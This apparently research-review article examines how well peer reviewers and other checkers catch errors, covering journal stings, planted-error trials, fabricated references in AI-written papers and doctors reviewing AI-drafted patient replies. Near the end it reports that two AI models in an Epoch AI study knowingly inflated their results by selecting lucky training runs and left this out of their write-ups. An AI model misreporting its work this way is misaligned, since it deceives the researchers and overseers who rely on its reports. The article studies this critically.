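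The journals in Peters and Ceci's study rejected eight of those nine papers, all of which they had previously published. If the papers had contained planted errors, the rejections would have looked like excellent detection. Prejudice against unknown institutions could explain the reversals, and so could undue leniency towards famous ones the first time. Peters and Ceci changed the names on all 12 papers, so these explanations are hard to separate from simple inconsistency. If journals rejected 80% of submissions at random, they would reject at least eight out of nine papers 44% of the time.

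### Deceiving editors

Like Peters and Ceci, Bohannon deceived the people he was testing. Malcolm Lader, the editor of the Sage journal, took responsibility for accepting the paper. But he argued that research depends on some trust, including trust in scientists from disadvantaged countries, and that the sting damaged that trust. Another editor, based in the Middle East, told Bohannon that he had lost his job because of the sting.

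Bohannon said he had wasted the time of few legitimate reviewers, since only 36 submissions received scientific comments. This is true, but it also means the burden fell mainly on the journals that were doing their job. PLOS ONE, for instance, carefully checked with the fictional authors that they had met its ethical requirements, sent the paper out for review and rejected it two weeks later on scientific grounds. It was the only journal to point out that the paper did not say how the animals used to produce the cells were treated.

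People also disputed whether the sting counted as research on human subjects. David Solomon, who took part in an online discussion of the sting, suggested that it had broken the rules for such research. The Harvard bioethicist Dan Wikler thought that those rules applied only superficially, as they might to a vast range of journalism that nobody considers wrong. Bohannon regarded his work as investigative journalism.

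Cobey and colleagues show that researchers can run a covert test within the usual rules. They posted their protocol in advance and used the lead investigator's real name. Afterwards they told every journal what they had done and withdrew the article. The editors had no chance to consent, but an independent ethics board had approved the deception.

The DOAJ accused Bohannon of racism for inventing African authors. He replied that he was trying to reproduce Noutcha's experience, and that an African scientist with no trace on the internet would arouse less suspicion than an American one. His reasoning is understandable, but because all the authors were African, the results cannot show whether journals treated them more leniently or more harshly than they would have treated others. Varying the affiliations at random would have made that comparison possible.

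### Stings with AI-written manuscripts

Bohannon needed a template and a program to produce hundreds of papers, which a language model makes much easier. For *Predatory publication of AI-generated research papers*, Burgiss, Tatum and colleagues (2024) used ChatGPT to write five papers on computing topics, with wordy arguments, impossibly good results and entirely fabricated references. They made 256 submissions to suspected predatory journals, which accepted 55, rejected 10 and gave no decision on the other 191. The journals therefore accepted 21% of all submissions and 85% of those they decided on. The second figure is close to the 87% acceptance rate in Bohannon's data for publishers only on Beall's list. For ethical reasons, the team avoided journals it expected to be legitimate, so its results apply only to journals where careful review was least likely.

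In November 2025, Pascual Diago, a professor of mathematics education at the University of Valencia, submitted a single article to the *Clinical Journal of Obstetrics and Gynecology*, which had invited him to write for it although he had never worked in the field. ChatGPT had written the article, which was about teaching mathematics through obstetric metaphors and supposedly giving patients "mild cravings for prime numbers". Its references included non-existent journals and authors with names like Cheatillo. Diago describes the submission in Retraction Watch's *Forget pickles and ice cream*.

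Nine days later the journal accepted the article subject to minor changes, which included citing unrelated chemistry journals. Diago highlighted random passages in yellow, added more invented references and received final acceptance within an hour. He refused to pay the $2,949 fee, but the journal published the article anyway.

OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Article Exposes Predatory Scientific Journal* (2026) classes Diago's sting as an AI incident. ChatGPT saved Diago some work, but the journal would probably also have accepted an article he had written himself. One commenter found that OpenAlex, a database of scholarly works, had already indexed the article, which Bohannon had tried to prevent in his own sting by withdrawing his papers.

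A more plausible fake fooled reviewers for at least one round. Sirio Cocozza and Giuseppe Palma had an AI model write a paper, with equations and references, on "magnetic resonance audiometry", a scanning technique that does not exist. The reviewers asked only for minor revisions, according to ESR's *AI can generate a scientific paper from scratch*. These reviewers, though, faced the same difficulty as those who reviewed the grievance studies papers with invented data.

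*記者用AI產出兩篇科學稿，IEEE期刊預檢發現引用問題* (林, 2026) describes a similar experiment done with the journal's consent. In 2026 the journalist Benjamin Skuse asked IEEE and Jenny Mahoney, executive editor of its journal *IEEE Access*, for permission before giving her two AI-written optics papers. Free versions of ChatGPT and Gemini had written the first, about a study that never took place. One screening tool flagged 12 of the paper's references as fabricated, and another could not verify 24.

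The second paper came from FARS, an automated research system that ran a computational study and wrote it up. Mahoney found no fabricated references in it, but her team would have rejected it for relying heavily on preprints, papers that have not been peer reviewed. She also spotted meaningless labels in the figures that the screening tools had missed.

*IEEE Access* stopped both papers at screening, so no peer reviewer saw either. Mahoney also knew she was taking part in a test, which may have made her check more carefully. The 12 flagged references were natural errors, not planted ones, so they can't be used to calculate a detection rate.

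## Trials that inserted known errors into manuscripts

Most of the journals in Bohannon's sting sent him little more than a decision, so we can learn more from his data about how often journals accept flawed papers than about how often reviewers notice the flaws. Medical journals had already tested hundreds of their own reviewers in controlled trials, and the average reviewer reported between a quarter and a third of the serious errors planted in the manuscripts.

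### Three trials with similar results

For *Who reviews the reviewers?* (1998), Baxt, Waeckerle and colleagues invented a clinical trial in which an injection of the drug propranolol relieved the pain of acute migraine. They planted 10 major and 13 minor errors in the manuscript and sent it to all 262 reviewers of the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. Of the 203 who replied, 199 recommended a decision:

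| Recommendation | Reviewers | Major errors found | Minor errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 15 | 17.3% | 11.8% |
| Revise | 67 | 29.6% | 22.0% |
| Reject | 117 | 39.1% | 25.2% |

On average, the 199 reviewers found 34% of the major errors and 23% of the minor ones. Those who rejected the paper found the most but still missed about six in ten of the major errors. Of all the reviewers, 68% did not notice that the paper's results failed to support its conclusions.

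In the same year Godlee, Gale and Martyn published a trial at the *BMJ*, a general medical journal. They took a real paper that the journal had accepted but not yet printed, inserted eight errors of method, analysis and interpretation, and sent it to 420 reviewers. They mainly tested whether reviewers do better when they cannot see the authors' names or when they have to sign their reports. Neither significantly changed the number of errors found. The 221 reviewers who replied found a median of two errors, according to HowStuffWorks. Nobody found more than five, and 16% found none. So 84% found at least one, compared with the 34% of visible reviews that named any flaw in Bohannon's sting, although a paper with eight errors also gives a reviewer more chances to find one.

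The largest of the three trials, also at the *BMJ*, tested whether training helps reviewers. In *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (2004), Schroter, Black and colleagues took three published papers, removed the authors' names, changed the titles and planted nine major and five minor errors in each. They chose randomised trials of ways to organise clinical work, such as keeping medical records, so that reviewers from any specialty could judge them. About 600 reviewers agreed to take part (609 in this report, 607 in a later one). All received the first paper before any training and the other two over the following months. Two researchers independently counted the major errors noted in each review, without knowing who had written it, and their counts agreed closely.

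In *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008), reviewers found on average 2.58 (29%) of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 (30%) in the second and 3.0 (33%) in the third.

Individual reviewers differed widely. *Keep calm and carry on* gives a standard deviation of 1.9 errors around the average of 2.58. If every reviewer had found each of the nine errors independently with a probability of 28.7%, the standard deviation would have been about 1.4 (the square root of 9 × 0.287 × 0.713). The extra spread means that a reviewer who reported one error was more likely than average to report others. Some reviewers were probably more skilled or more careful, but some may also have chosen to write short reports.

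### Which errors reviewers found

In each of the three papers, Schroter and colleagues' reviewers found biased randomisation more often than any other error. A randomised trial assigns patients to treatments by chance so that the groups start out alike. If doctors can influence who goes into which group, for instance by sending healthier patients to the new treatment, a difference in results may have nothing to do with the treatment. Any course on reading clinical trials covers this problem, and a reviewer can check for it in the methods section alone.

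Over 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper had spotted the biased randomisation, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not reject it. Those who did not reject it also found fewer errors overall. Baxt and colleagues found the same pattern. Finding serious errors may lead reviewers to reject a paper, which is the obvious explanation, but reviewers who already dislike a paper may also look harder for reasons to reject it. Neither trial can separate these two effects.

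Schroter and colleagues particularly warn editors not to rely on reviewers to notice major errors about a study's context. Such errors are arguably harder to spot because detecting them requires knowledge from outside the manuscript. A reviewer can judge a randomisation method from its description, but has to know the earlier research to recognise that a paper misrepresents it.

A paper's result can also affect whether reviewers notice its errors. Emerson and colleagues sent 210 reviewers for two orthopaedic journals one of two versions of a trial report, which differed only in whether the treatment had worked. According to *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), a summary from the European Association of Science Editors, reviewers found more errors in the version that reported no difference and gave the methods higher marks in the version that reported success. A detection rate measured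 with one paper may therefore not apply to another, because reviewers may be more likely to miss the same error when the result is positive.

Some errors are hard for almost everybody to find. Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues had 260 readers examine a published trial report with natural (not planted) discrepancies, meaning sets of statements or results that cannot all be true. The readers missed 95% of the 39 discrepancies, according to an editorial summarised in NHS's *Effect of revealing authors conflicts of interests in peer review*. The reviewers in the three trials did far better, even though judging a trial's design takes more expertise than recognising a contradiction. The tasks differ too much to establish that natural errors are generally harder to find than planted ones, but the results do show that detection rates could be very different for planted contradictions between numbers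 and planted faults in randomisation.

### The effect of training

In *Peer review*, Martyn (2011) retells the first *BMJ* trial, which he helped run, as an imaginary conversation between Socrates and a journal editor. The editor admits that hardly anyone is trained to review papers, and Socrates concludes that the journal asked untrained people to do a difficult job and then took the trouble to prove that they were not very good at it.

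Schroter and colleagues tested whether training would help by randomly assigning the reviewers to a full day of face-to-face training, a self-taught package or no training. Both kinds of training covered what editors want from a review and how to appraise a randomised trial. The reviewers received the second paper two to three months later and the third about six months after that.

| Average number of major errors found, out of nine | Self-taught | Face-to-face | No training |
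|---|---|---|---|
| Second paper | 3.14 | 2.96 | 2.13 |
| Third paper | 3.37 | 3.18 | 2.71 |

On the second paper, the self-taught reviewers found one more error than the untrained ones (35% of the errors versus 24%). On the third, the advantage shrank to about two thirds of an error and was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for each reviewer's starting level and for multiple comparisons. It shrank because the untrained reviewers improved more than the trained ones. They may have learned from practice, or the third paper's errors may have been easier to find.

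*What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* (2023), a systematic review of ten randomised trials by the health-evidence organisation Cochrane, also reports a small benefit. Trained reviewers found an average of 3.25 errors out of nine and untrained reviewers found 2.7, a difference of 0.55 (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.90). Cochrane rates this finding as low-certainty. It comes from a single trial with 418 reviewers, and the numbers match those for the third paper in Schroter and colleagues' trial when both trained groups are combined. Cochrane's estimate is therefore another analysis of the same reviews, so it does not independently confirm the benefit.

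Training had a more lasting effect on the reviewers' verdicts. On the second paper, 92% of the self-taught reviewers recommended rejection, compared with 76% of the untrained ones. On the third, the figures were 91% and 74%. Schroter and colleagues considered rejection the right recommendation for papers this bad, but the trial included no good papers, so it cannot show whether training made reviewers more discerning or just harsher.

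### Two or three reviewers

A paper usually has two or three reviewers, who together should find more errors than one would alone. Suppose each reviewer has a 28.7% chance of reporting any given error, the average for the first of Schroter and colleagues' papers, and so a 71.3% chance of missing it. If two reviewers work independently, the chance that both miss it is 0.713², or 51%, so at least one reports it 49% of the time. With three reviewers, that rises to 1 − 0.713³, or 64%. In general, *k* independent reviewers who each find a share *p* of the errors together find a share of 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

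This calculation assumes that all the errors are equally hard to find, which the trials contradict. When some errors are easy and others hard, the second reviewer mostly repeats what the first has already reported. The table compares three invented sets of nine errors, in each of which a single reviewer finds 2.58 on average:

| Reviewers | All nine equally hard | Three found by 60% of reviewers, six by 13% | Three found by 86% of reviewers, six by nobody |
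|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 29% | 29% |
| 2 | 49% | 44% | 33% |
| 3 | 64% | 54% | 33% |
| 10 | 97% | 83% | 33% |

For two reviewers, the loss equals the variance of the detection rate across errors, which is about five percentage points in the middle column. The right-hand column is an extreme case, in which ten reviewers find only the three errors that two would very probably have found. The other six could be impossible to see without the raw data or the code.

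The middle column is probably closer to the *BMJ* papers than the column to its left, because reviewers found biased randomisation much more often than the average error. A researcher with the original reports could check this by drawing pairs of reviewers at random and counting the errors that at least one of them reported.

If the editor picks reviewers at random, differences between them do not lower these averages, because the 28.7% already includes the careless reviewers' results. But editors choose reviewers for their knowledge of the topic, and people with the same training tend to have the same blind spots, so someone with different skills may add more than another specialist. Bruce, Chauvin and colleagues (2016), in *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, combined randomised trials and found that adding a statistical reviewer improved the final manuscript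 by 0.58 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.19 to 0.98). That estimate comes from two trials at one Spanish medical journal, which measured how well the papers were reported and did not count errors.

### Reviewers who stop early

A reviewer who has found three fatal flaws has little reason to look for or report more. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, reviewed the *BMJ*'s paper with eight errors without knowing it was a test. She recalled years later in a letter to Times Higher Education that she had told the journal the paper would probably never be publishable, listed three fatal flaws and offered a fuller list if the editors wanted one. They never asked for it, so even if she had seen all eight errors, her score in the trial would have been three at most. She was sure many other reviewers had done the same.

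Richard Smith, then editor of the *BMJ*, replied that Greenhalgh had no evidence about the other reviewers and that, as far as he could remember, she was wrong, though his memory is not much better evidence than her guess. He also pointed out that the journal had run similar studies more than once. But repeating a test doesn't help if reviewers stop early each time, and Schroter and colleagues acknowledge that some of their reviewers may have done so.

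Baxt and colleagues' figures make it possible to see how much stopping early could matter. The 82 reviewers who recommended acceptance or revision found 27% of the major errors on average. They had no rejection to justify briefly, and those who wanted a revision had good reason to list whatever the authors needed to fix. So stopping early after a fatal flaw is a poor explanation for what they left out. For the 117 who recommended rejection, it is a plausible one:

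- If they reported everything they noticed, the average for all 199 reviewers is the observed 34%.
- If they noticed half as many errors again as they reported, it rises to 46%.
- If every one of them noticed all ten major errors, it rises to 70%.

The last of these is very generous, because it requires that 117 people each saw ten major errors but mentioned four on average. When reviewers stop listing errors early, the trials underestimate what they notice, perhaps substantially, but reviewers almost certainly did miss many of the errors.

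An editor who rejects the paper does not need to know about the fourth flaw. But if the editor asks the authors to fix the listed problems instead, an error that the reviewer noticed but did not mention can be published, so the lower figure is the relevant one for revisions.

### Crowded papers and willing participants

Schroter and colleagues admit that nine major errors in one paper are far more than a *BMJ* reviewer would usually see. One glaring error puts a reviewer on guard and makes the rest easier to find, and people generally look less hard for problems they seldom meet, so the trials may overestimate how often reviewers would catch a single error in an otherwise good paper. But a paper with many errors also gives reviewers more reason to stop early and leaves less room in the report for each error, which lowers the detection rate. The trials cannot show which effect is larger, because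 none of them varied the number of errors in a paper.

Schroter and colleagues told the reviewers the papers were part of a study. Knowing that someone would examine their reports could have made the reviewers more careful and raised the detection rate. They could also have made less effort because nothing was at stake, and all three groups spent less time on the third paper than on the earlier ones. Some reviewers searched the literature and discovered the papers came from published articles. Some of them assumed the work must be good, while others realised somebody had tampered with it and searched harder for errors.

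Godlee and colleagues could check whether reviewers perform differently when they know they are being studied. Four of their five groups knew they were taking part in a study, though not that it involved planted errors. The fifth received the paper as an ordinary request to review. Judging by the numbers Bruce and colleagues give for the other four groups, the fifth had 60 reviewers, of whom 37 replied. In their abstract, Godlee and colleagues combine this group with the one whose instructions were otherwise the same, and report that reviewers in the combined group found an average of 1.9 errors. The other three groups averaged 1.7, 2.1 and 1.8. This suggests that knowing about a study makes no large difference, but a comparison with only 37 unaware reviewers could easily miss a moderate one.

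The choice of participants probably raised the detection rate. Only 48% of the reviewers whom Schroter and colleagues considered for their trial were eligible and agreed to take part. Those who dropped out after one review found an average of 2.11 errors in the first paper, while those who reviewed at least one more found 2.67. If the people who declined at the outset resembled the dropouts, the journal's reviewers as a whole would have done worse than the published averages. Dropping out also explains most of the apparent improvement from the first paper to the second, since the reviewers who stayed improved only from 2.67 to 2.71.

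### Errors of unequal weight

Counting the errors a reviewer finds gives every error the same weight. A reviewer who reports only that the randomisation was biased scores one out of nine, even though that remark may be enough to keep a worthless trial from being published, while a reviewer who lists three lesser problems scores three. If reviewers concentrate on the most important errors, this method underestimates how well they review.

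Baxt and colleagues' reviewers found major errors more often than minor ones, whatever they recommended for the manuscript. The average reviewer found about 28% of the 23 errors when all were counted equally, and 31% when each major error counted three times as much as a minor one. The weights are arbitrary, but they change the result little because the reviewers missed most errors of both kinds.

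Only 32% of the reviewers noticed the most important problem, that the results did not support the conclusions. This was slightly below the 34% average for major errors. That problem alone should have stopped the paper, so giving more weight to serious errors would not have improved the reviewers' scores on this manuscript. They were better at judging the paper overall than at listing its errors, since 59% advised rejection and only 8% acceptance. But when a paper is rejected, its authors and the next journal they send it to still don't learn about the errors that no reviewer mentioned.

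### False alarms

Every reviewer in the three trials received a manuscript with planted errors, so the trials give no false alarm rate to compare with their detection rates. *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* (2019), a later study of natural errors in 119 manuscripts describing randomised trials, suggests that false alarms are common. Two experienced assessors judged nine aspects of each manuscript, such as whether it fully described the randomisation and the outcomes measured. They rated 421 of the 1,071 items inadequate and 650 adequate. The journals' usual reviewers had flagged 19% of the inadequate items and 20% of the adequate ones, so their objections on these questions were no more accurate than random guesses.

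Early-career researchers assessed the same manuscripts with COBPeer, an online tool that presented the items one by one. They detected 84% of the inadequate items and wrongly flagged 37% of the adequate ones. Part of their advantage came from having to give an answer on every item, whereas ordinary reviewers choose what to comment on. An incomplete description is also easier to look for than a flaw in a study's reasoning. Still, the comparison shows how much detection rates can depend on what reviewers have to check. The drawback was that about four in ten of the early-career researchers' objections were to items that the experienced assessors considered adequate.

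## Fabricated references and other errors that review let through

Unlike the errors planted in the medical journals' trials, natural errors come with no record of how many there are. Researchers have counted fabricated references on a larger scale than any other kind of natural error, because a computer can check whether a cited work exists without understanding the paper that cites it.

### How a model invents a reference

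A language model writes a few letters or a word at a time, picking something likely to follow the text so far. It does not look references up unless it runs a search. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) explain in *GhostCite* that it combines things that often occur together in a field, such as well-known surnames, a leading conference and the usual technical terms. References follow a rigid, easily imitated format, so an invented one looks as tidy as a real one. Models tend to get famous papers right, because these appear so often in the training data, and to make up obscure ones.

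Xu and colleagues asked 13 models, released between December 2024 and September 2025, for references in 40 areas of computer science. Half of the roughly 332,000 references were invalid. The invalid share ranged from 14% for DeepSeek's model to 95% for Tencent's, and was higher for works supposedly published recently. The study asked for references in bulk, so these rates may not apply when a researcher asks for a source for one sentence.

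Letting the models search online made no consistent difference in this experiment, but Xu and colleagues turned search on through an outside service, which may not have activated the companies' own search tools. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that search reduces fabrication but doesn't eliminate it.

Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, sorted 100 fabricated references from papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, into five forms:

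| Form | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wholly invented | 66 | An article on avatars by "John Smith and Jane Doe" in a real engineering journal |
| Part real, part false | 27 | A real paper with two authors missing, one added and the wrong conference |
| Real identifier, wrong work | 4 | A working link to a paper with a different title and different authors |
| Unfilled template | 2 | A paper by "Firstname Lastname and Others" |
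| Plausible title only | 1 | A non-existent article credited to a researcher who wrote similar ones |

Ansari sorted all the references alone, and the last form overlaps with the first. He also reports that every reference combined several forms of deception, but this result follows largely from his method, because he assigned each reference two categories.

The difference between the first two forms matters when counting or planting fabricated references. Searching for the title exposes a wholly invented work. For the reference in the second row, the search would find the real paper, and the reader would have to compare the authors and the conference to notice the error. Strictly speaking, that reference is inaccurate rather than fabricated, since the work exists.

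People can also spread false references without using a model. Xu and colleagues found the same wrong title for a well-known paper in 16 conference papers, and traced it to the "cite" button on OpenReview, a website that many AI conferences use for reviewing. Ansari found one of his 100 references in an early version of another group's preprint. He suspects a model had learned it in training, but an author could just as well have copied it.

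### The NeurIPS references

Ansari took his data from GPTZero, a company that makes AI-detection software. GPTZero scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 accepted papers with a tool that flags references it cannot find on the web or in academic databases. Its staff checked each flagged reference by hand and identified 100 probable fabrications in 53 papers, about 1.1% of those scanned. Most of these papers had only one or two. GPTZero has a commercial interest in finding fabrications, but it published the list, so others can check it.

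Three to five reviewers had read each of these papers. A reviewer can see that "Firstname Lastname" is not a real author without searching a database, so the reviewers of that paper probably did not read the reference list closely. Or one of them may have noticed the placeholder and either assumed the authors would fill it in or reported it to authors who never did.

Xu and colleagues checked 2.2 million references in 56,381 papers from eight AI and computer security conferences between 2020 and 2025. Their software flagged 2,530 references, which 16 assistants spent about a month examining. Only 739 (29%) were invalid. Another 1,301 were valid references that the software failed to match, and 490 pointed to websites and other non-academic sources. The software wrongly flagged fewer than one in a thousand sound references, but invalid ones were so rare that most of its flags were false alarms.

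The share of papers with an invalid reference stayed between 0.76% and 0.98% from 2020 to 2024, then rose to 1.61% in 2025. AI tools are a likely cause of the increase, but invalid references also appeared in published papers before language models were widely used.

### Two audits of the biomedical literature

In May 2026 *The Lancet* published an audit by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and his colleagues. It covered 2,471,758 papers that entered the open-access part of PubMed Central, a large archive of biomedical articles, between January 2023 and mid-February 2026. According to HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026), the papers contained 125.6 million references. The team excluded 23% of these and checked the 97.1 million that carried a PubMed identifier, a number pointing to a record in the main biomedical index.

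CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes how a program retrieved the record for each identifier and compared it with the details in the reference. If a mismatch survived several filters, the program searched for the cited work in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. It classed a reference as fabricated if no database contained the work, and as a reference error if the work existed but had a different identifier. The team found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. In one 2025 paper on a urological operation, 18 of the 30 references were fabricated. All 18 fitted the paper's narrow topic and named real urologists as authors.

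The audit's best-known result is a rise from about 4 to 57 fabricated references per 10,000 papers. The figure caption in Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026) shows that this rate counts references rather than affected papers. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) puts the share of papers affected at one in 2,828 in 2023 and one in 277 in early 2026. One in 277 is about 36 per 10,000, so affected papers had about 1.6 fabricated references each on average.

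The program's precision was 91%, so about one in eleven of the references it classed as fabricated was not. Practical Neurology points out that Topaz and his colleagues did not estimate the program's recall, the share of all fabricated references that it found. The true number of fabricated references could be much higher. A work that does not exist has no PubMed identifier of its own, so many fabricated references were probably among the 23% that the team excluded. The audit also could not determine whether a given reference came from an AI tool, a careless author or a paper mill, a business that sells fraudulent manuscripts.

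*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from the preprint servers arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN and a 10% sample of recent papers in PubMed Central. The researchers searched for each title in two large databases and matched 95.1% of the references. They then used a language model to remove non-academic sources and repair badly extracted titles, searched again, and looked up the remaining references in Google Scholar.

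Some real works are missing from all these databases, so a reference that was still unmatched was not necessarily fabricated. They therefore used the unmatched rate from before language models came into wide use as a baseline for ordinary errors, and counted only the excess over it as fabricated. For example, if 1% of references had gone unmatched before 2023 and 1.4% afterwards, the estimated fabrication rate would be 0.4%. This method estimates a total but does not show which references are fabricated.

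By August 2025, an estimated 0.21% of references on bioRxiv were fabricated, compared with 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, which mainly hosts social science and law. Zhao and colleagues estimated 146,932 fabricated references in the four collections in 2025, assuming that the trends continued to the end of the year. Anything else that made references harder to match after 2022 would inflate this number. But the rates were higher in fields and papers whose wording showed more signs of AI use, which suggests that language models account for much of the excess.

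Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 fabricated references in PubMed Central for August 2025 alone, twice as many as Topaz and his colleagues found in their *Lancet* audit of more than three years of papers. The *Lancet* audit left out references without identifiers and counted only those that failed every search, so it probably missed many. Zhao and colleagues' estimate depends on how well the old baseline still describes ordinary errors. Both audits show a steep rise from 2024, which is much better established than the number of fabricated references in any one year.

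### The missing denominator

An audit of published papers finds only the errors that reviewers missed. Calculating a detection rate also requires counting the errors they caught, which normally disappear before publication. GPTZero would have found the same 100 fabricated references in the NeurIPS papers whether reviewers had caught 20 others, for a detection rate of 17% (20 out of 120), or 900 others, for a rate of 90% (900 out of 1,000).

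GPTZero's scan of NeurIPS 2025 covered only accepted papers, which left out roughly 16,000 of the 21,575 submissions. Some of those were probably rejected for other reasons, with fabricated references that nobody noticed. The overlap between independent reviewers' findings can be used to estimate how many errors remain, but this requires the reviewers' reports as well as the finished papers.

Zhao and colleagues partly solved the problem by comparing preprints with their published versions. Authors often post a preprint around the time they submit to a journal, so it shows which errors were there before review. The team traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to the versions in PubMed Central. Of the fabricated references in the preprints, 85.3% were still there after publication. Journals and authors had removed the rest, about one in seven.

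This removal rate could be higher or lower than the reviewers' detection rate. It makes reviewers look better than they were if authors found a mistake themselves, a copy editor queried it, or the authors cut the paragraph containing the reference for some other reason. But the comparison also leaves out papers that journals never published, including any they rejected because a reviewer spotted the fabrications. Suppose that for every 100 fabricated references in the traced preprints, reviewers caught another 20 in papers that journals then rejected. Even if reviewers also prompted all the removals, they would have caught about 35 out of 120, or 29%.

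Zhao and colleagues also obtained 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected, and estimated that 78.8% of the non-existent references submitted to arXiv passed moderation. The moderators do not systematically check reference lists, so many of the other 21.2% were probably in manuscripts they rejected for being poor in other ways.

### Do reviewers check references?

Xu and colleagues also surveyed researchers about how they handle references. Of the 94 who gave usable answers, 30 answered as reviewers. Of these 30, 23 (76.7%) did not thoroughly check references, and 24 (80%) had never suspected a fake one.

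With only 30 reviewers, the exact 95% confidence interval for the first figure runs from 58% to 90%. That interval assumes a random sample, but Xu and colleagues recruited people through social media and by emailing 300 authors and committee members, so researchers who already worried about fake references may have been more likely to respond. The answers are also self-reported. In the same survey, 86.7% reported verifying references, yet 41.5% admitted copying reference entries without checking them. Reviewers may similarly have overstated their diligence, which would make the true share who do not check thoroughly even higher.

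The second figure is weaker evidence of carelessness than it appears. If 1% of papers contain a fabricated reference, a reviewer who has read ten papers has about a 10% chance of having seen one (1 − 0.99^10). Most such reviewers would never have suspected a fake even if they had checked every reference.

Reviewers also have little reason to think that checking references is their job. In the survey, 91.5% of respondents held authors primarily responsible for citation accuracy and only 3.2% held reviewers responsible. Looking up 30 to 50 references takes time that an unpaid reviewer might better spend on the methods. Some reviewers may notice a problem and not report it, since 44.4% of those asked about suspicious references said they would verify them privately or ignore them. Automated checks at submission, which 70.2% of respondents strongly supported, would avoid much of this work. Someone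 would still have to deal with the false alarms.

### Errors that a reference check would miss

A real reference can still fail to support the sentence that cites it. Zhao and colleagues consider this problem more common than invented titles, and think no automatic method can yet detect it reliably. Checking that a source exists also does not test the paper's own experiments and reasoning, where experts have found serious faults in AI-written research that nobody had planted.

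Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. The agents, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 in model credits and computing time for experiments. Researchers from the original teams then graded the results like conference submissions. They had spent months on the same questions, so they could judge the work in far more depth than an ordinary reviewer with a few hours.

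The reviewers rejected both papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The lower-scoring paper was about detecting when new data differ from a model's training data. The agent tried several signals from inside a model, found that none worked well, and concluded that no such signal could help. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this "a huge leap" and a kind of proof by example. A reviewer could spot this error from the text alone by comparing the conclusion with what the agent had tested.

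The other paper was about the personas that language models adopt. David Africa, one of its reviewers, objected that the agent seemed to have hand-picked the traits it studied, that one of its measures might be circular, and that its training dataset was small and poorly justified. Recognising these design faults takes some knowledge of what a fair test in the field would look like, and correcting the wording or the references would not fix them.

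Both papers also cited far fewer works than the originals, with 16 references against 52 in one case and 36 against 69 in the other. A short reference list is not necessarily an error, but the reviews also faulted the papers for adding little to earlier work. A program that looks up every listed reference cannot detect that an important one is missing.

Two papers are too few to say how often AI-written research has such faults. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way, which may have made them harsher. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge both problems, and disclose that some of their core team were already known to doubt that AI will soon improve itself at runaway speed. A repeat of one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had similar weaknesses. The specific criticisms are more convincing than the scores because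 other experts can check those criticisms against the experiments.

In these experiments, Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results in the final papers. Researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, had a different experience, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). They gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of computing time to invent a training technique better than a strong existing one, then compared the results with a recent human invention that neither model had seen. Sol achieved at best 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for its slower training, and Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

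Both models nevertheless reported inflated results. They had repeated nearly identical training runs, whose scores vary by chance, and used the lucky ones. If the scores from ten runs of a useless method are normally distributed around the old score, the best will average about 1.5 standard deviations above it. The models' transcripts show that both recognised that using lucky runs would falsely raise their scores. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them.

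The write-ups also described the new methods at length, although those methods had little effect, and barely acknowledged the earlier work they drew on. The human invention was probably in the training data of a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, which scored higher by partly reconstructing it, without any mention of where the idea came from.

Owen and Bye call the write-ups misleading rather than directly untrue. A reviewer who knew the field might have recognised the borrowed ideas. The repeated runs were much harder to detect, because a reviewer with only Sol's write-up would have had no reason to suspect them. Epoch AI's researchers could read the transcripts, which journals and conferences do not normally ask authors to submit.

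## Experiments that gave people faulty AI-written text

An experimenter who plants errors in AI-written text can count both the errors people catch and the ones they miss, which is not possible in an audit of published papers. Researchers have mostly done this with doctors and students, who read short texts or asked a chatbot for answers. These experiments give some evidence of how readily people accept wrong output from an AI system and what makes them more careful.

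### Doctors checking replies to patients

More than 100 health systems use AI to help doctors answer the messages that patients send through online portals. The AI system drafts a reply, and the doctor is supposed to check it before sending. Biro and colleagues tested this check in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, published in npj Digital Medicine in 2025. They gave 20 primary care doctors in the Baltimore-Washington area 18 patient messages, each with an AI-generated draft reply, and asked them to review and edit the drafts. Four drafts contained planted errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes:

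- The name of a medication had a typo.
- The advice on COVID-19 vaccination was out of date.
- The reply overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot.
- The reply blamed a stomach bug for a child's symptoms, which pointed to diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal*, 20 doctors reviewed four faulty AI-written drafts of replies to patients. At least 13 doctors missed each error, and the average doctor missed about two thirds of the errors. Five doctors caught the diabetic emergency, and one doctor corrected all four drafts.

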